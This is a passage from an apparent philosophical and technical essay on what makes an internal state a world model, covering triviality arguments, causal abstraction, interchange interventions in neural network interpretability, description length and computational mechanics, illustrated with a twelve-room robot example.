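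Chalmers responds by requiring that the states have parts, that each part occupy its own region of the object, and that the transitions be correct for every combination of the parts' states. An object could still meet these requirements without performing the computation if every part kept a record of all the others, but with three parts it would triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10^47 times as large. Chalmers accepts that no physically possible object could do this, but he still regards the logical possibility as a flaw. He suggests also requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but doesn't work out the details. *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* names eleven other philosophers who have defended the computational theory of mind against such arguments. They generally accept that an unrestricted map is useless, but disagree about which restrictions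 to add.

### A spring that follows the road

Under the Internal Model Principle, a controller counts as a model if it runs by its own transition rule and has a different state for each state of the outside world. Thobani argues that a bicycle's suspension spring meets both criteria.

The outside world is the ground under the front wheel. Its state consists of the present height and the change in height to come. Thobani stipulates a road on which each change is half the one before, until a change falls below 0.1, after which the road is level. The spring's state likewise consists of its length and the coming change in length. A greater height pushes harder on the spring and so gives it a different length. Suppose each centimetre of height shortens the spring by half a centimetre:

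| Moment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of road (cm) | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.55 |
| Length of spring (cm) | 20 | 19.6 | 19.4 | 19.3 | 19.25 | 19.225 |

From moment 5 on, nothing changes. Each height gives the spring a different length, so the spring meets the second criterion. It also meets the first, because we can write a rule for it without mentioning the road. Each change in length is half the last, until a change falls below 0.05, and then the changes stop. The principle's four assumptions hold as well. For instance, if a level bicycle counts as success and the error signal is the change in the force on the spring, the signal stops exactly when the bicycle is level.

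But the spring fits this rule only because the road does. On a road with different bumps it would fit a different rule, and on an irregular road it would fit none. If someone pushed the spring in by 0.4 cm on level ground and let go, it would return to its old length, although under the rule it should shorten by another 0.2 cm. Chalmers requires a system to make the right transition however it got into a state, so by his standard the spring does not follow the rule even on Thobani's road.

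### A rock that keeps time with the waves

One could strengthen the principle by requiring that the outside world have no effect on the controller while regulation is perfect. This would exclude the spring, but Thobani's second counterexample, a rock, meets even the stronger version.

Waves hit a beach at regular times, alternately high and low. The rock contains a clock, perhaps in the form of a reliable pattern of radioactive emission. If the wave at time 0 is high, it throws the rock far up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. The rock stays where it lands, and no later wave affects it. Its state is therefore a pair, the clock reading and the place. These are the waves that accompany each pair:

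| Clock reading | Rock on the beach | Rock on the seabed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | high | low |
| 1 | low | high |
| 2 | high | low |
| 3 | low | high |

We can sort the pairs into two groups, one containing "beach at an even time" and "seabed at an odd time" and the other containing the rest. The first group always accompanies a high wave and the second a low one, and each group always leads to the other. The rock therefore meets both criteria. It is Chalmers's object with a clock and a dial, except that here the first wave sets the dial.

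Thobani's general recipe puts two states of the rock in the same group exactly when they occur with the same state of the outside world. To find the group for clock reading 50, the person drawing up the groups starts with the recorded first wave and applies the waves' rule fifty times. The rock never does this calculation. Suppose instead that every wave were the same height as the first. The rock would go through the same states as before, and we could again get a perfect match by grouping all the beach states as "high" and all the seabed states as "low". Since the same rock fits both patterns, it can't contain the information that the waves alternate.

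### What the spring and the rock lack

Thobani objects, among other things, that the spring can't be run offline. Once the wheel is off the ground, the spring's length no longer carries any information about the road, let alone the next bump. Thobani credits the requirement that a model can be run offline, or decouplability, to the philosopher Rick Grush. Paweł Gładziejewski calls it detachability. This requirement excludes the spring but not the rock, which has had no contact with the sea since the first wave. Thobani also doubts that a model must be completely decouplable. For example, the register that counts along with the cleaning trolley runs by itself only while the robot and the trolley are together, and an error signal corrects it whenever they are apart.

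Requiring decouplability would also exclude many state models. A register that copies the number on the wall depends on its surroundings at every step, just as the spring does. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately use a weaker criterion for neural networks, under which a world model must represent the current state in some nontrivial way but need not simulate the results of actions. It is therefore reasonable to require predictive models to run offline, but a system that can't do so may still have a state model.

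A model must also have states that someone can identify without first looking at the thing it models. The spring meets this condition because its length can be measured with a ruler. The rock does not, Thobani argues, because its states are grouped by the waves they are matched to, so one would have to know the wave to identify the group. A list of each group's members would avoid this, but the clock has infinitely many states, so nobody could store the list. The members would need to have something in common besides the wave.

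In this example they do. "On the beach at an even time, or on the seabed at an odd time" is a short rule, and a bather who could read the clock could use it to predict the waves without looking at the sea. But the bather can only arrive at the rule by knowing that the waves alternate. If the waves followed a complicated pattern, the bather would have to work through all of it, and the rock would supply only the time and the first wave. So this requirement comes in degrees, and it excludes the rock to the extent that reading the rock takes work.

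Use is the only one of these requirements that clearly excludes both examples. The spring doesn't use its length to predict the ground or choose an action, and its length matches the road only because the road pushes on it. Nothing in the rock responds to which group it is in. Thobani proposes that a genuine model has variables that an agent uses to predict variables in the target, where the agent may be the controller or a person. Whether an object is a model then depends partly on who is using it, so the rock could become part of a model for the bather. Use without prediction would be too weak a requirement, because the twelve-entry charger policy uses the room number at every step without predicting anything.

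### The enactivist reply

Under Thobani's proposal, every model is a representation. Enactivists, who understand cognition as something an organism does in its surroundings, reject this. *A tale of two densities* (Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston, 2020) criticizes the view that the brain contains generative models, which are probabilistic models of how hidden causes produce sensations, and that the organism uses these models like maps. On this view, a generative model shares structure with the world, helps guide action, works offline, and lets the organism detect errors.

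Ramstead and colleagues agree that an organism's internal states can be interpreted as encoding a best guess about what is causing its sensations, but they deny that any brain state encodes the generative model. They say that the organism's adaptive behaviour "entails" the model, because it brings about the statistical relations the model describes and keeps the organism in the states characteristic of its kind. On their view, the model is found in the organism's whole interaction with its surroundings, rather than in a component that another part of the brain reads.

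Thobani replies that enactivists who use "model" this way should worry that their notion is too weak, and would need another way to exclude the trivial cases. They could require that a system select actions according to their expected results, as the organisms Ramstead and colleagues write about do. Neither the spring nor the rock selects anything. But Thobani also points out that many people want internal models because, as in Craik's account, a model lets an organism try out an action without performing it. It is hard to see how a model that exists only in the organism's actions could do that. The enactivist account may well describe how animals stay alive, but it then uses "model" for something different from what Craik described.

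### Restricting the map by interventions, cost and use

One way to restrict the map is to require that it still hold when someone interferes. The spring fails this test as soon as someone pushes it in by hand. The rock passes when someone carries it from the beach to the seabed, because it changes groups and then changes back at the next tick, as the rule for alternating waves requires. But the rock fails when someone interferes with the sea. Suppose a harbour master can close a barrier, after which every wave is low. The clock reading and the rock's place are the same whether or not the barrier is closed, but the waves differ, so no grouping of the rock's states can fit both cases. The robot's 36-entry table passes the corresponding test in the ring because it has a separate entry for each action.

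The robot's log of its moves passes too, although nobody has added them up, so interventions alone do not restrict the map enough. But reading the room from the log takes more work with every move, whereas a register gives it in one step. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg limit this work in their definition by requiring an intrinsically simple function, such as a linear one, from the network's internal state to a simplified image of the process that generates its data. This would exclude the rock even if its clock showed only "even" or "odd". A high wave corresponds to "beach and even" or "seabed and odd", and no linear function of place and parity can separate those two combinations from the other two. A slightly more complex function can, so whether the rock is excluded depends on how much complexity one allows.

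An agent may not benefit from a match even when the map from its inner states to the world is easy to compute. Suppose the robot adds up its moves in a register, and anyone can read its position there at a glance, but the register isn't connected to the motors, which respond only to the numbers on the walls. The robot would reach the charger just as often without the register, even though the register passes the tests of intervention and efficiency. Restricting the map by use means requiring that the agent's success depend on the match, a condition that the philosopher Nicholas Shea has developed in detail. If the register did control the motors, changing its content from 3 to 9 would send the robot clockwise, the long way round to the charger.

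## What does it take to mirror the causal structure of the world?

A match between inner states and the world matters more if it still holds after someone intervenes, for example by closing the harbour barrier or overwriting the robot's register. Researchers in causal inference have given exact definitions of such a match. They write the world and the model as causal equations and compare what happens to each when someone intervenes.

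### Causes as equations

A structural causal model is a list of variables, together with equations that each give one variable's value as a function of its direct causes. Background variables have no equations because their values are set outside the model, and an assignment of values to all of them is called a context. Given a context, we can solve the equations one by one, in order, to find the values of all the other variables. An intervention replaces the equations of one or more variables with constants and leaves the other equations unchanged.

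Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, give the example of a room with two light bulbs and a window. The room is light if either bulb is on or daylight comes in. To model taking out the first bulb, we replace its equation with "off". The equation for the light in the room still holds, so it gives the right answer without that bulb. Each model also has a list of permitted interventions. Here people can take out bulbs, but they can't reach the switch and there are no curtains, so the only permitted interventions are removing one bulb or both.

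In the twelve-room ring, let P be the robot's present room, A its move (1, −1 or 0) and N its next room. The equation for N is

N = P + A (mod 12),

where "mod 12" means taking the remainder after division by 12, so that 11 + 1 gives 0. Each lamp has an equation of its own, with a coin toss as a background variable. Carrying the robot to room 5 by hand replaces the equation for P with P = 5.

### Two routes to the same result

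Rubenstein and colleagues define an exact transformation from a detailed model to a coarse one. It needs two maps. The abstraction map f turns detailed states into coarse ones, as before. A second map, g, turns each permitted intervention i on the detailed model into an intervention g(i) on the coarse one. There are again two routes to a coarse result. One can intervene on the detailed model, work out its new state and apply f, or one can translate the intervention with g and work out the new state of the coarse model. The transformation is exact if both routes agree for every permitted intervention, including that of doing nothing:

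f(detailed model under i) = coarse model under g(i).

If chance plays a role, both sides are probability distributions. Each permitted coarse intervention must also be the translation, under g, of something a person could do to the detailed system. Finally, g must preserve the order of interventions. For example, taking out both bulbs extends taking out the first, so the translation of the larger change must include the translation of the smaller one.

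The homomorphism introduced earlier covers only the agent's actions, whereas an exact transformation covers every intervention on the list, including any the agent could not carry out.

Suppose a coarse model of the ring leaves out the lamps and keeps only the remainder of each room number after division by 4. Rooms 3, 7 and 11 all have remainder 3. One step clockwise leads from them to rooms 4, 8 and 0, which all have remainder 0. The rule "add the move, mod 4" gives the correct remainder for every room and move, including the step from room 11 to room 0, because 12 is a multiple of 4.

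Division by 5 doesn't work:

| Remainder mod 5 | Rooms | Rooms one step clockwise | Their remainders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 5, 10 | 1, 6, 11 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 | 1, 6, 11 | 2, 7, 0 | 2, 2, 0 |
| 2 | 2, 7 | 3, 8 | 3, 3 |
| 3 | 3, 8 | 4, 9 | 4, 4 |
| 4 | 4, 9 | 5, 10 | 0, 0 |

Rooms 1 and 11 both have remainder 1, but a clockwise step leads from room 1 to remainder 2 and from room 11 to remainder 0. The rule "add the move, mod 5" is wrong for only two of the 36 combinations of room and move: clockwise from room 11 and anticlockwise from room 0. But no rule that uses only the remainder and the move can be exact, because a clockwise step from remainder 1 has more than one possible result.

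Medical researchers once made a similar mistake by treating total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease. Some experiments found that raising it increased the risk, while others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, and according to the consensus that Rubenstein and colleagues cite, LDL is bad for the heart and HDL is good for it. Two diets can raise total cholesterol by the same amount but have opposite effects on the heart if one raises LDL and the other raises HDL, so raising total cholesterol has no single effect either.

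### Stricter definitions

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, show that the definition of exact transformation is too easy to satisfy. Suppose two unrelated models allow only the empty intervention, and one context in each model has probability 1. Each model then produces a single state. If f maps one of these states to the other, each model is an exact transformation of the other.

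Allowing any choice of g also causes problems. Suppose that in one room, the second of two lamps copies the first, and people may set only the first lamp. In another room, the lamps are independent, but people may only set both at once, and to the same value. If g pairs "set the first lamp" with "set both lamps", each room is an exact transformation of the other, although only the first has a causal link between the lamps.

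Beckers and Halpern therefore require the two routes to agree in every context, so that choosing convenient probabilities cannot hide a bad match. They also require every coarse state to correspond to some detailed state, which prevents the coarse model from containing possibilities that the detailed one lacks. Finally, g can no longer be chosen freely, because f determines it. To translate an intervention, one applies f to all the detailed states compatible with it. If the results are exactly the coarse states compatible with some coarse intervention, that intervention is the translation. Otherwise, the original has no translation and cannot be on the list. Under the mod 4 map, for instance, carrying the robot to room 5 translates to setting the remainder to 1. A coarse model that meets these conditions is called a τ-abstraction, after the symbol for the abstraction map.

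A *strong* abstraction must hold for every intervention that f can translate, and the translations must include every possible intervention on the coarse model. This excludes some sensible models. For example, a moving object can be described by its mass, height and velocity, or more coarsely by its kinetic and potential energy. Setting only the mass translates to doing nothing in the coarse model, because any pair of energies is still possible with a suitable height and velocity. But at a given height and velocity, changing the mass changes the energies, while the translated intervention leaves them the same. The coarse model is still an ordinary τ-abstraction if the only allowed interventions set mass, height and velocity together.

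Beckers and Halpern expect *constructive* abstraction to be the most useful kind in practice. It is a strong abstraction that divides the detailed variables into separate groups, one for each coarse variable and one for the variables the coarse model ignores. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that these groups show where each coarse variable is in the detailed system, which an exact transformation alone does not. In the mod 4 model, the present remainder depends only on P, the next remainder depends only on N, and the lamps are in the ignored group.

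### Measuring the error

Few scientific models are exact. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) discusses a climate model that summarizes wind speeds and sea temperatures at many points in the Pacific as one wind variable and one temperature variable. The model can identify El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific, but it predicts the effects of wind only approximately.

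To measure the error, Beckers and colleagues take every permitted intervention in every context, compare the coarse states at the ends of the two routes, and record the largest distance between them. They choose the translation of contexts that makes this number smallest. An error of zero means the model is a τ-abstraction. Researchers have to choose the distance measure, since they may care about some variables more than others.

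For the mod 5 model, we can measure error as the number of steps between the predicted and true remainders around the circle of five remainders. Going clockwise from room 11, the rule predicts remainder 2 and the true remainder is 0, so the error is 2, the largest possible. We can reduce the largest error to 1 by changing the rule so that the remainder stays at 1 when the robot goes clockwise from remainder 1, and stays at 0 when it goes anticlockwise from remainder 0. The new rule is wrong for these moves in all three rooms of each group, but never by more than one step.

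Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that worst cases are often irrelevant. When people set a room's temperature to 70°F, they don't consider superheating one corner and freezing the rest until the average is right. One version of the measure therefore averages over the detailed ways of carrying out each coarse intervention. If rooms 1, 6 and 11 are equally likely, the average error for a clockwise step from remainder 1 is 2/3 under the original rule and 1 under the cautious rule, so the original rule is better by this measure. So how often each situation comes up can affect which of two models mirrors the environment more closely.

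### The bell in room 0

Now suppose a bell rings whenever the robot is in room 0, where the charger is. Let B record whether the bell is ringing and C whether the robot is charging. In the ring itself, the robot's position causes both:

B = 1 exactly when P = 0, and C = 1 exactly when P = 0.

A rival model has the same equation for the bell but treats the bell as the cause of charging:

B = 1 exactly when P = 0, and C = B.

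The two models agree in all twelve rooms, so no recording of the robot's normal operation could distinguish them. Carrying the robot from room to room doesn't help, because the bell and charging still occur together. But if someone rings the bell by hand while the robot is in room 5, the rival model wrongly predicts that the battery will charge. If someone muffles the bell in room 0, the rival model wrongly predicts that charging will stop.

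If interventions are allowed only on the robot's position, the rival model is even a τ-abstraction. It is not a strong abstraction, because that would also have to cover interventions on the bell. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a coarse model loses a causal link but is still an exact transformation of the detailed model.

One could permit only the agent's own actions as interventions. A robot that can only move would then have a correct causal model, and its mistaken belief about the bell would do it no harm. But if an engineer gave it an arm, it might ring the bell in room 5 and wait there for its battery to fill. Permitting anything that might happen in the environment would expose the mistake before the robot had an arm, but nobody could list all such interventions for a real environment. The choice matters most for agents that must cope with changes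 in their surroundings, which are the subject of theorems by Richens and colleagues.

### Finding the algorithm inside the agent

So far the environment has been the detailed system, and the coarse model has been a rule such as "add the move, mod 12". A robot doesn't contain rules in this form, however. It contains circuits, and a trained neural network contains large arrays of numbers. The claim that these circuits follow the rule is also a claim of causal abstraction, but with the agent's workings as the detailed system:

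```
twelve rooms  ---->  "add the move, mod 12"  <----  robot's circuits
            abstraction                    abstraction
```

A world model may require both arrows. The rule written on a blackboard is an exact abstraction of the robot's movements, but the blackboard is not part of the robot. A robot's circuits may also follow a simple rule that fits nothing in its environment. Having both arrows is still not enough. An oven dial with twelve positions follows the same rule when someone turns it, yet bolting it to the robot would not give the robot a model of the ring. Something also has to turn the dial when the robot moves, and the robot has to respond to the dial's position.

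Separating the two arrows also helps locate errors. Suppose the robot's table has a wrong entry, in which going clockwise from room 7 leads to room 9. An algorithm that includes this error is an exact abstraction of the circuits, but not of the ring.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) develops the idea that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of that system. Its main example is a puzzle about two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. A natural algorithm has a variable for each pair, recording whether it matches, and an output that compares the two variables.

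Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that implements this algorithm. Each object is a number. One unit computes the first number minus the second, another computes the second minus the first, and both replace negative results with zero. If the numbers are equal, both units output zero. Otherwise, only one does. The variable "the first pair matches" therefore corresponds to these two units having the same value.

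The usual test is an interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on a source input, record part of its internal activity, and insert it while the network processes a different input, the base. For example, only the first pair might match in the base, so the answer is "no", while the second pair matches in the source. If the inserted activity carries the variable "the second pair matches", the network should now answer "yes", as the algorithm does after the same change. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), 100 percent means that the abstraction is exact, and lower values measure how closely it approximates the network. In practice, researchers can try only a sample of swaps. Overwriting the robot's register with the number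 it held in another room is also an interchange intervention.

Trained networks rarely assign a variable to particular units. When researchers trained a network on the matching puzzle, they couldn't find groups of units that corresponded to the variables. They did find the variables after rotating the space of the units' activity so that each new axis mixed the old ones. The technique, distributed alignment search, learns a suitable rotation from examples. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains, it rotates the activity for the base and the source, swaps the relevant part, rotates the result back, and lets the network continue.

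### Any algorithm in any network

The definitions do not require the change of axes to be a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allow any reversible function, which they call an alignment map. They prove that, under the five assumptions below, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task, as far as interchange interventions can show.

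- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- No layer of the network loses information, so different inputs always produce different activity.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm: each variable can have a unit of its own, in the right order, and every layer has a unit to spare.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

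The proof builds the alignment map layer by layer. Because the activity in a layer still determines the input, the map can calculate the value of the algorithm's variable from that activity, even if the network itself never does. The map puts this value on its own axis and uses the spare axes to hold the information needed for later steps. After a swap, the map has to lead back to a pattern of activity from which the rest of the network produces the algorithm's answer, and the third assumption guarantees that such a pattern exists.

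Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable. They prove that transformers, the usual architecture for language models, almost surely meet the second assumption when their weights are random, if one ignores rounding. They concede that the third can fail in theory.

Sutter and colleagues then tried to learn such maps. For the matching puzzle, they used a network of three layers with 16 units each and tested three candidate algorithms. The first computes whether each pair matches, the second does this only for the left pair, and the third copies the first object and computes everything else in one step. With rotations, accuracy for the two matching algorithms dropped sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that their variables are easiest to find early in the network. With flexible non-linear maps, their accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The copying algorithm's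 accuracy stayed near 50 percent, no better than guessing, with every kind of map. They attribute this to a map that was too small, because the first object's identity still seemed to be present in the network's activity.

More surprisingly, even when the network's weights were random, the most flexible maps reached over 80 percent for the algorithm that compares both pairs. A random network can't solve the puzzle, so the theorem doesn't cover this case, and the maps must have supplied much of the solution.

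The second experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each model had to supply the recipient's name to complete a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other. The candidate algorithm has one variable, the order in which the names appear. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, but non-linear maps fitted the algorithm to models of every size, and the fit was perfect when the weights were random. In the largest model, which began to master the task only after about 3,000 training steps, the most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout training. Linear maps came close to perfect only at the end, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

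Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, but if they allow all maps, they learn almost nothing from a perfect match.

### Which maps to allow

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and compare it with Putnam's argument about the rock. They still regard implementation under an unrestricted map as a legitimate minimal notion, because it shows how to control the network by matching every change to the algorithm with a change to the network that has the same effect. But they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour, since an explanation should also help to predict what the network will do with new inputs. If a child learns to solve the matching puzzle with faces by comparing each pair, we can expect the child to solve it with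 arrows too. An artificial map gives no reason to expect a network to generalise in this way. In one experiment that Geiger and colleagues cite, variables found with linear maps did help to predict how a model would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as prices in another currency.

To show how artificial the maps are, they also mention that Sutter and colleagues could not learn them even with multi-layered reversible networks. This is true only of the maps for the copying algorithm, since those for the other two algorithms were easy enough to learn.

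A result from Sutter and colleagues supports the emphasis on new inputs. The learned map for the language models failed when the names in the test sentences differed from those in the training sentences. They describe the map in their theorem as an extreme form of overfitting, because it fits the given cases without capturing a general rule.

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps. One argument for this is that later parts of a network or brain can easily read information stored in linear form. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also limits how much the linear maps may magnify the activity. But some small networks trained to repeat sequences store them in a form that no linear map can read. It also isn't always clear what counts as linear. Language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which Sutter and colleagues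 list as a non-linear representation and Geiger and colleagues treat as a multidimensional linear one. A robot might similarly store its room as an angle, with 30 degrees for each room. Going clockwise would then rotate two coordinates, which is a linear operation, but a researcher who looked for the room number along a single axis would not find it.

Another way to choose the maps is to use what is already known about the subject. For language models, Salhan and Voudouris suggest using linguistic theory to narrow the search, in *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*. This approach works only where a good theory already exists.

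The interventions may need restricting as well. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that a swap can push a network into a state it never reaches by itself. Normally inactive pathways may then affect the output, so the network can respond as the algorithm predicts even if it doesn't usually work that way.

Testing maps on new inputs only partly solves the problem. For the robot that only logs its moves, a map that lists the right room for every log of ten moves fails once the log has eleven. But a map that adds up the moves works for logs of any length, so excluding it also requires a limit on how much a map may calculate.

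## How compact and how cheap to run must a model be?

Limiting how much an interpretation map may calculate prevents an observer from doing the agent's computation. But the agent could still skip that computation by looking up answers that someone stored in it beforehand. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Its replies would be as good as a person's, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster.

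Li, Viégas and Wattenberg make a similar point using tic-tac-toe. A program could predict the next board perfectly from a table with one row for each sequence of moves, but they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. Their definition therefore concerns a network's internal workings, not its accuracy. The table would have 549,946 rows, although only 5,478 different boards can occur.

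The equivalent device for the twelve-room ring is a table that lists the outcome of every ten-step plan from every starting room, which takes 12 × 3^10 = 708,588 entries. The rule behind them, "add or subtract one, modulo 12", fits on one line. A correct table gives the right result for everything the robot could do in ten steps, so causal abstraction alone doesn't exclude it.

The problem with the large table is that it lists whole plans, not that it is a table. The 36-entry table of single moves is also a table, but the robot can use it repeatedly, starting each lookup from the result of the previous one, to work out plans of any length. A robot that looks up whole plans has no entry for a plan of eleven steps. It could look up the first ten moves, and then the last move followed by nine "stays", but it would then be using part of the large table as if it were the small one.

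The two tables also differ in how many entries become wrong when the world changes. Suppose someone builds a wall between rooms 11 and 0, and a robot that runs into it stays where it is for that step. Two of the 36 entries in the small table are now wrong. In the large table, 191,744 entries are wrong, about 27 percent, because every plan that crosses between rooms 11 and 0 depends on the same fact about them.

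A device that answers far more questions than it has parts must use the same parts for many answers, so compactness is evidence that a device reuses its parts in this way. A complete table for plans of 180 steps would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, so any real robot that handles such plans must contain something other than one.

### Length, memory, time and data

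"Efficient" can refer to several costs, and a device that is cheap by one measure may be expensive by another. These are the costs of three ways to find out where a ten-step plan leads:

| | Table of ten-step plans | Table of single moves | Rule for adding moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of description | 708,588 entries | 36 entries | one line |
| What the robot must remember as it reads the plan | starting room and all moves so far | room reached so far | room reached so far |
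| Time to find the outcome | 1 lookup | 10 lookups | 10 additions |
| Trials needed to learn it | 708,588 | 36 | 14 |

The large table is the fastest but the worst in every other respect. The 14 trials for the rule are one clockwise trip round the ring and one try at each of the other two moves. They are enough only if the robot already assumes that a move has the same effect in every room, and the new wall would prove that assumption wrong.

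The standard measure of length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object and then stops. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, list its drawbacks for describing natural processes. No general procedure can calculate it, the program must reproduce the object exactly, noise included, and it is highest for random sequences, which have no structure. A long record of one of the ring's flickering lamps would have a very high Kolmogorov complexity, although the only thing to understand about the lamp is that it is random.

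The minimum description length principle allows for noise. It selects the model H that minimizes the total length of two parts:

L(H) − log₂ P(data | H).

The first part is the number of bits needed to write down the model, and the second is the number needed to write down the data using the model. Suppose we know the robot's moves over 1,000 steps and want to record the rooms it reached. Without a model, each room takes log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, so the record takes about 3,600 bits. With the 36-entry table, we need about 130 bits for the table and almost none for the rooms. The table of ten-step plans would take about 2.5 million bits. Recording the lamps takes one bit per observation under every model, so adding a pattern for them to the model would only make the description longer.

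Both measures depend on the language of the descriptions. In a language with a single symbol for "table of all ten-step plans on a twelve-room ring", the large table would have the shortest possible description. As Finzi, Qiu and colleagues explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), changing from one universal language to another changes an object's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, which depends on the two languages but not on the object. The constant hardly matters for a terabyte of data, but it may exceed the length of a rule that fits on one line. So it makes little sense to call a small model compact without saying which language it is written in. For an agent, the natural choice is its own hardware, because every table or symbol that someone builds into the agent uses some of that hardware.

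A short program that produces an object shows that the object is simple. But a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin implies that no proof in a given formal system can show that a particular object's shortest program is longer than a certain length. Finzi and colleagues put this length at no more than a few thousand bits for typical machines.

Neither measure includes running time. Leonid Levin's version of complexity adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Suppose the robot starts in room 0 and goes clockwise a billion times. One program adds one at every step, and another divides a billion by 12 and takes the remainder, which gives room 4. Since log₂ of a billion is about 30, the second program could be almost 30 bits longer than the first and still have lower complexity by Levin's measure. Charles Bennett's logical depth is the time the shortest program takes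 to produce an object, so an object with a short description can still be deep if that program runs for a long time.

### The smallest memory that predicts as well as the whole past

For an observer who watches a process without acting on it, the memory needed for the best possible prediction has an exact minimum. Shalizi and Crutchfield put two pasts into the same group if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

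past ~ past′ exactly when P(future | past) = P(future | past′) for every future.

These groups are the causal states of the process. The states and the probabilities of moving between them form its ε-machine (epsilon-machine).

Suppose a warning light in the ring always flashes in pairs. After each dark step or completed pair, a coin toss decides whether the light is dark for one step or lit for two. Pairs can follow each other without a gap, so a record might run dark, lit, lit, lit, lit, dark, lit, lit. An observer can tell whether a flash is the first or second of its pair by counting the flashes since the light was last dark, but not from the current flash alone. If the count is odd, the light will be lit at the next step, and if it is even, a coin toss decides. The process therefore has two causal states, "odd" and "even", however long the record is.

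| What the observer remembers | Uncertainty about the next step |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.92 bits |
| The last step | 0.87 bits |
| The causal state | 0.67 bits |
| The whole past | 0.67 bits |

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the ε-machine is the smallest predictor that forecasts as well as possible from the past, and the only one of its size. If a predictor grouped two pasts from different causal states, it would have to make the same forecast after both, and at least one of the forecasts would be wrong. Any predictor that forecasts as well as possible must therefore at least distinguish the causal states.

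They measure this memory by the entropy of the causal states, which they call statistical complexity. The light is in the "even" state two thirds of the time, which gives about 0.92 bits. An ordinary lamp in the ring has one causal state and a statistical complexity of zero, because nothing in its past helps to predict it. A trolley that moves one room clockwise at each step has twelve causal states and a statistical complexity of 3.6 bits, although its next position is always certain. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, statistical complexity measures structure separately from randomness.

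*The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) describes the ε-machine as a process's "effective theory", but the theory covers only what an observer would see. Shalizi and Crutchfield say they use "causal" in the weakest sense that mathematics allows, in which a cause is whatever the effect regularly follows. Someone who could see only the bell in room 0 and the robot's battery would learn that charging is correlated with the bell, but not what happens when someone rings it by hand. *Causal blankets* (2020) warns that causal states are guaranteed to support counterfactual claims only if the system is fully observed.

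Exact prediction can also require unlimited memory. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2025), in *Taxonomy of Prediction*, describe processes that look almost completely random but contain faint correlations over very long times. The past reveals very little about the future, but a perfect predictor must store a great deal to use it. In a typical process generated by a hidden Markov model (a model whose hidden state changes at random and produces the observations), the past gives a finite amount of information about the future, but the statistical complexity, which is the memory that exact prediction requires, is infinite. Any physical agent in such a world must accept some error, so a definition of a world model can't require both finite memory and the best possible predictions.

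### A world that no agent could tell from the original

What an agent sees depends partly on its own actions, so Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, extended causal states to systems with inputs. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, apply this idea to testing AI agents in simulated worlds before release. Accurate simulations take a lot of computation, but Rosas and colleagues argue that a simulation has to reproduce only the agent's interface, meaning the probability of each sequence of outcomes given each sequence of actions. The reasoning is the same as in the "brain in a vat" thought experiment, where a computer reads a brain's outgoing signals and supplies plausible incoming ones, and the brain may be unable to tell that it has no body.

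Rosas and colleagues build such simulations from transducers. A transducer is a machine with memory states that receives an action, then produces an outcome and moves to a new state with given probabilities. Every interface in which outcomes don't depend on later actions has at least one transducer, because a machine's states can record everything that has happened. Rosas and colleagues compare a transducer that does this to Funes, a character in a Borges story who cannot forget.

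Bisimulation makes a transducer smaller by merging states that behave alike. It merges two states if every action gives them the same probability of each outcome and the same probability of moving into each merged group. In the ring, it reduces 49,152 states to 12, because no robot, however intelligent, could tell the ring from a simulator that only tracks the robot's room and tosses a coin whenever the robot looks at a lamp.

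The smallest model an agent can maintain can be larger than the smallest simulator. Suppose the lamps stop flickering, and a separate coin toss at the start decides whether each one stays on or off. A simulator can still use the 49,152 full states. The robot can't, because it doesn't know whether the lamps it hasn't seen are on or off. To predict as well as possible, it must track which room it is in and whether each lamp is on, off or still unseen. Since the rooms it has seen always form one unbroken stretch, there are 540,696 such states once it has seen its first lamp, eleven times as many as the simulator needs.

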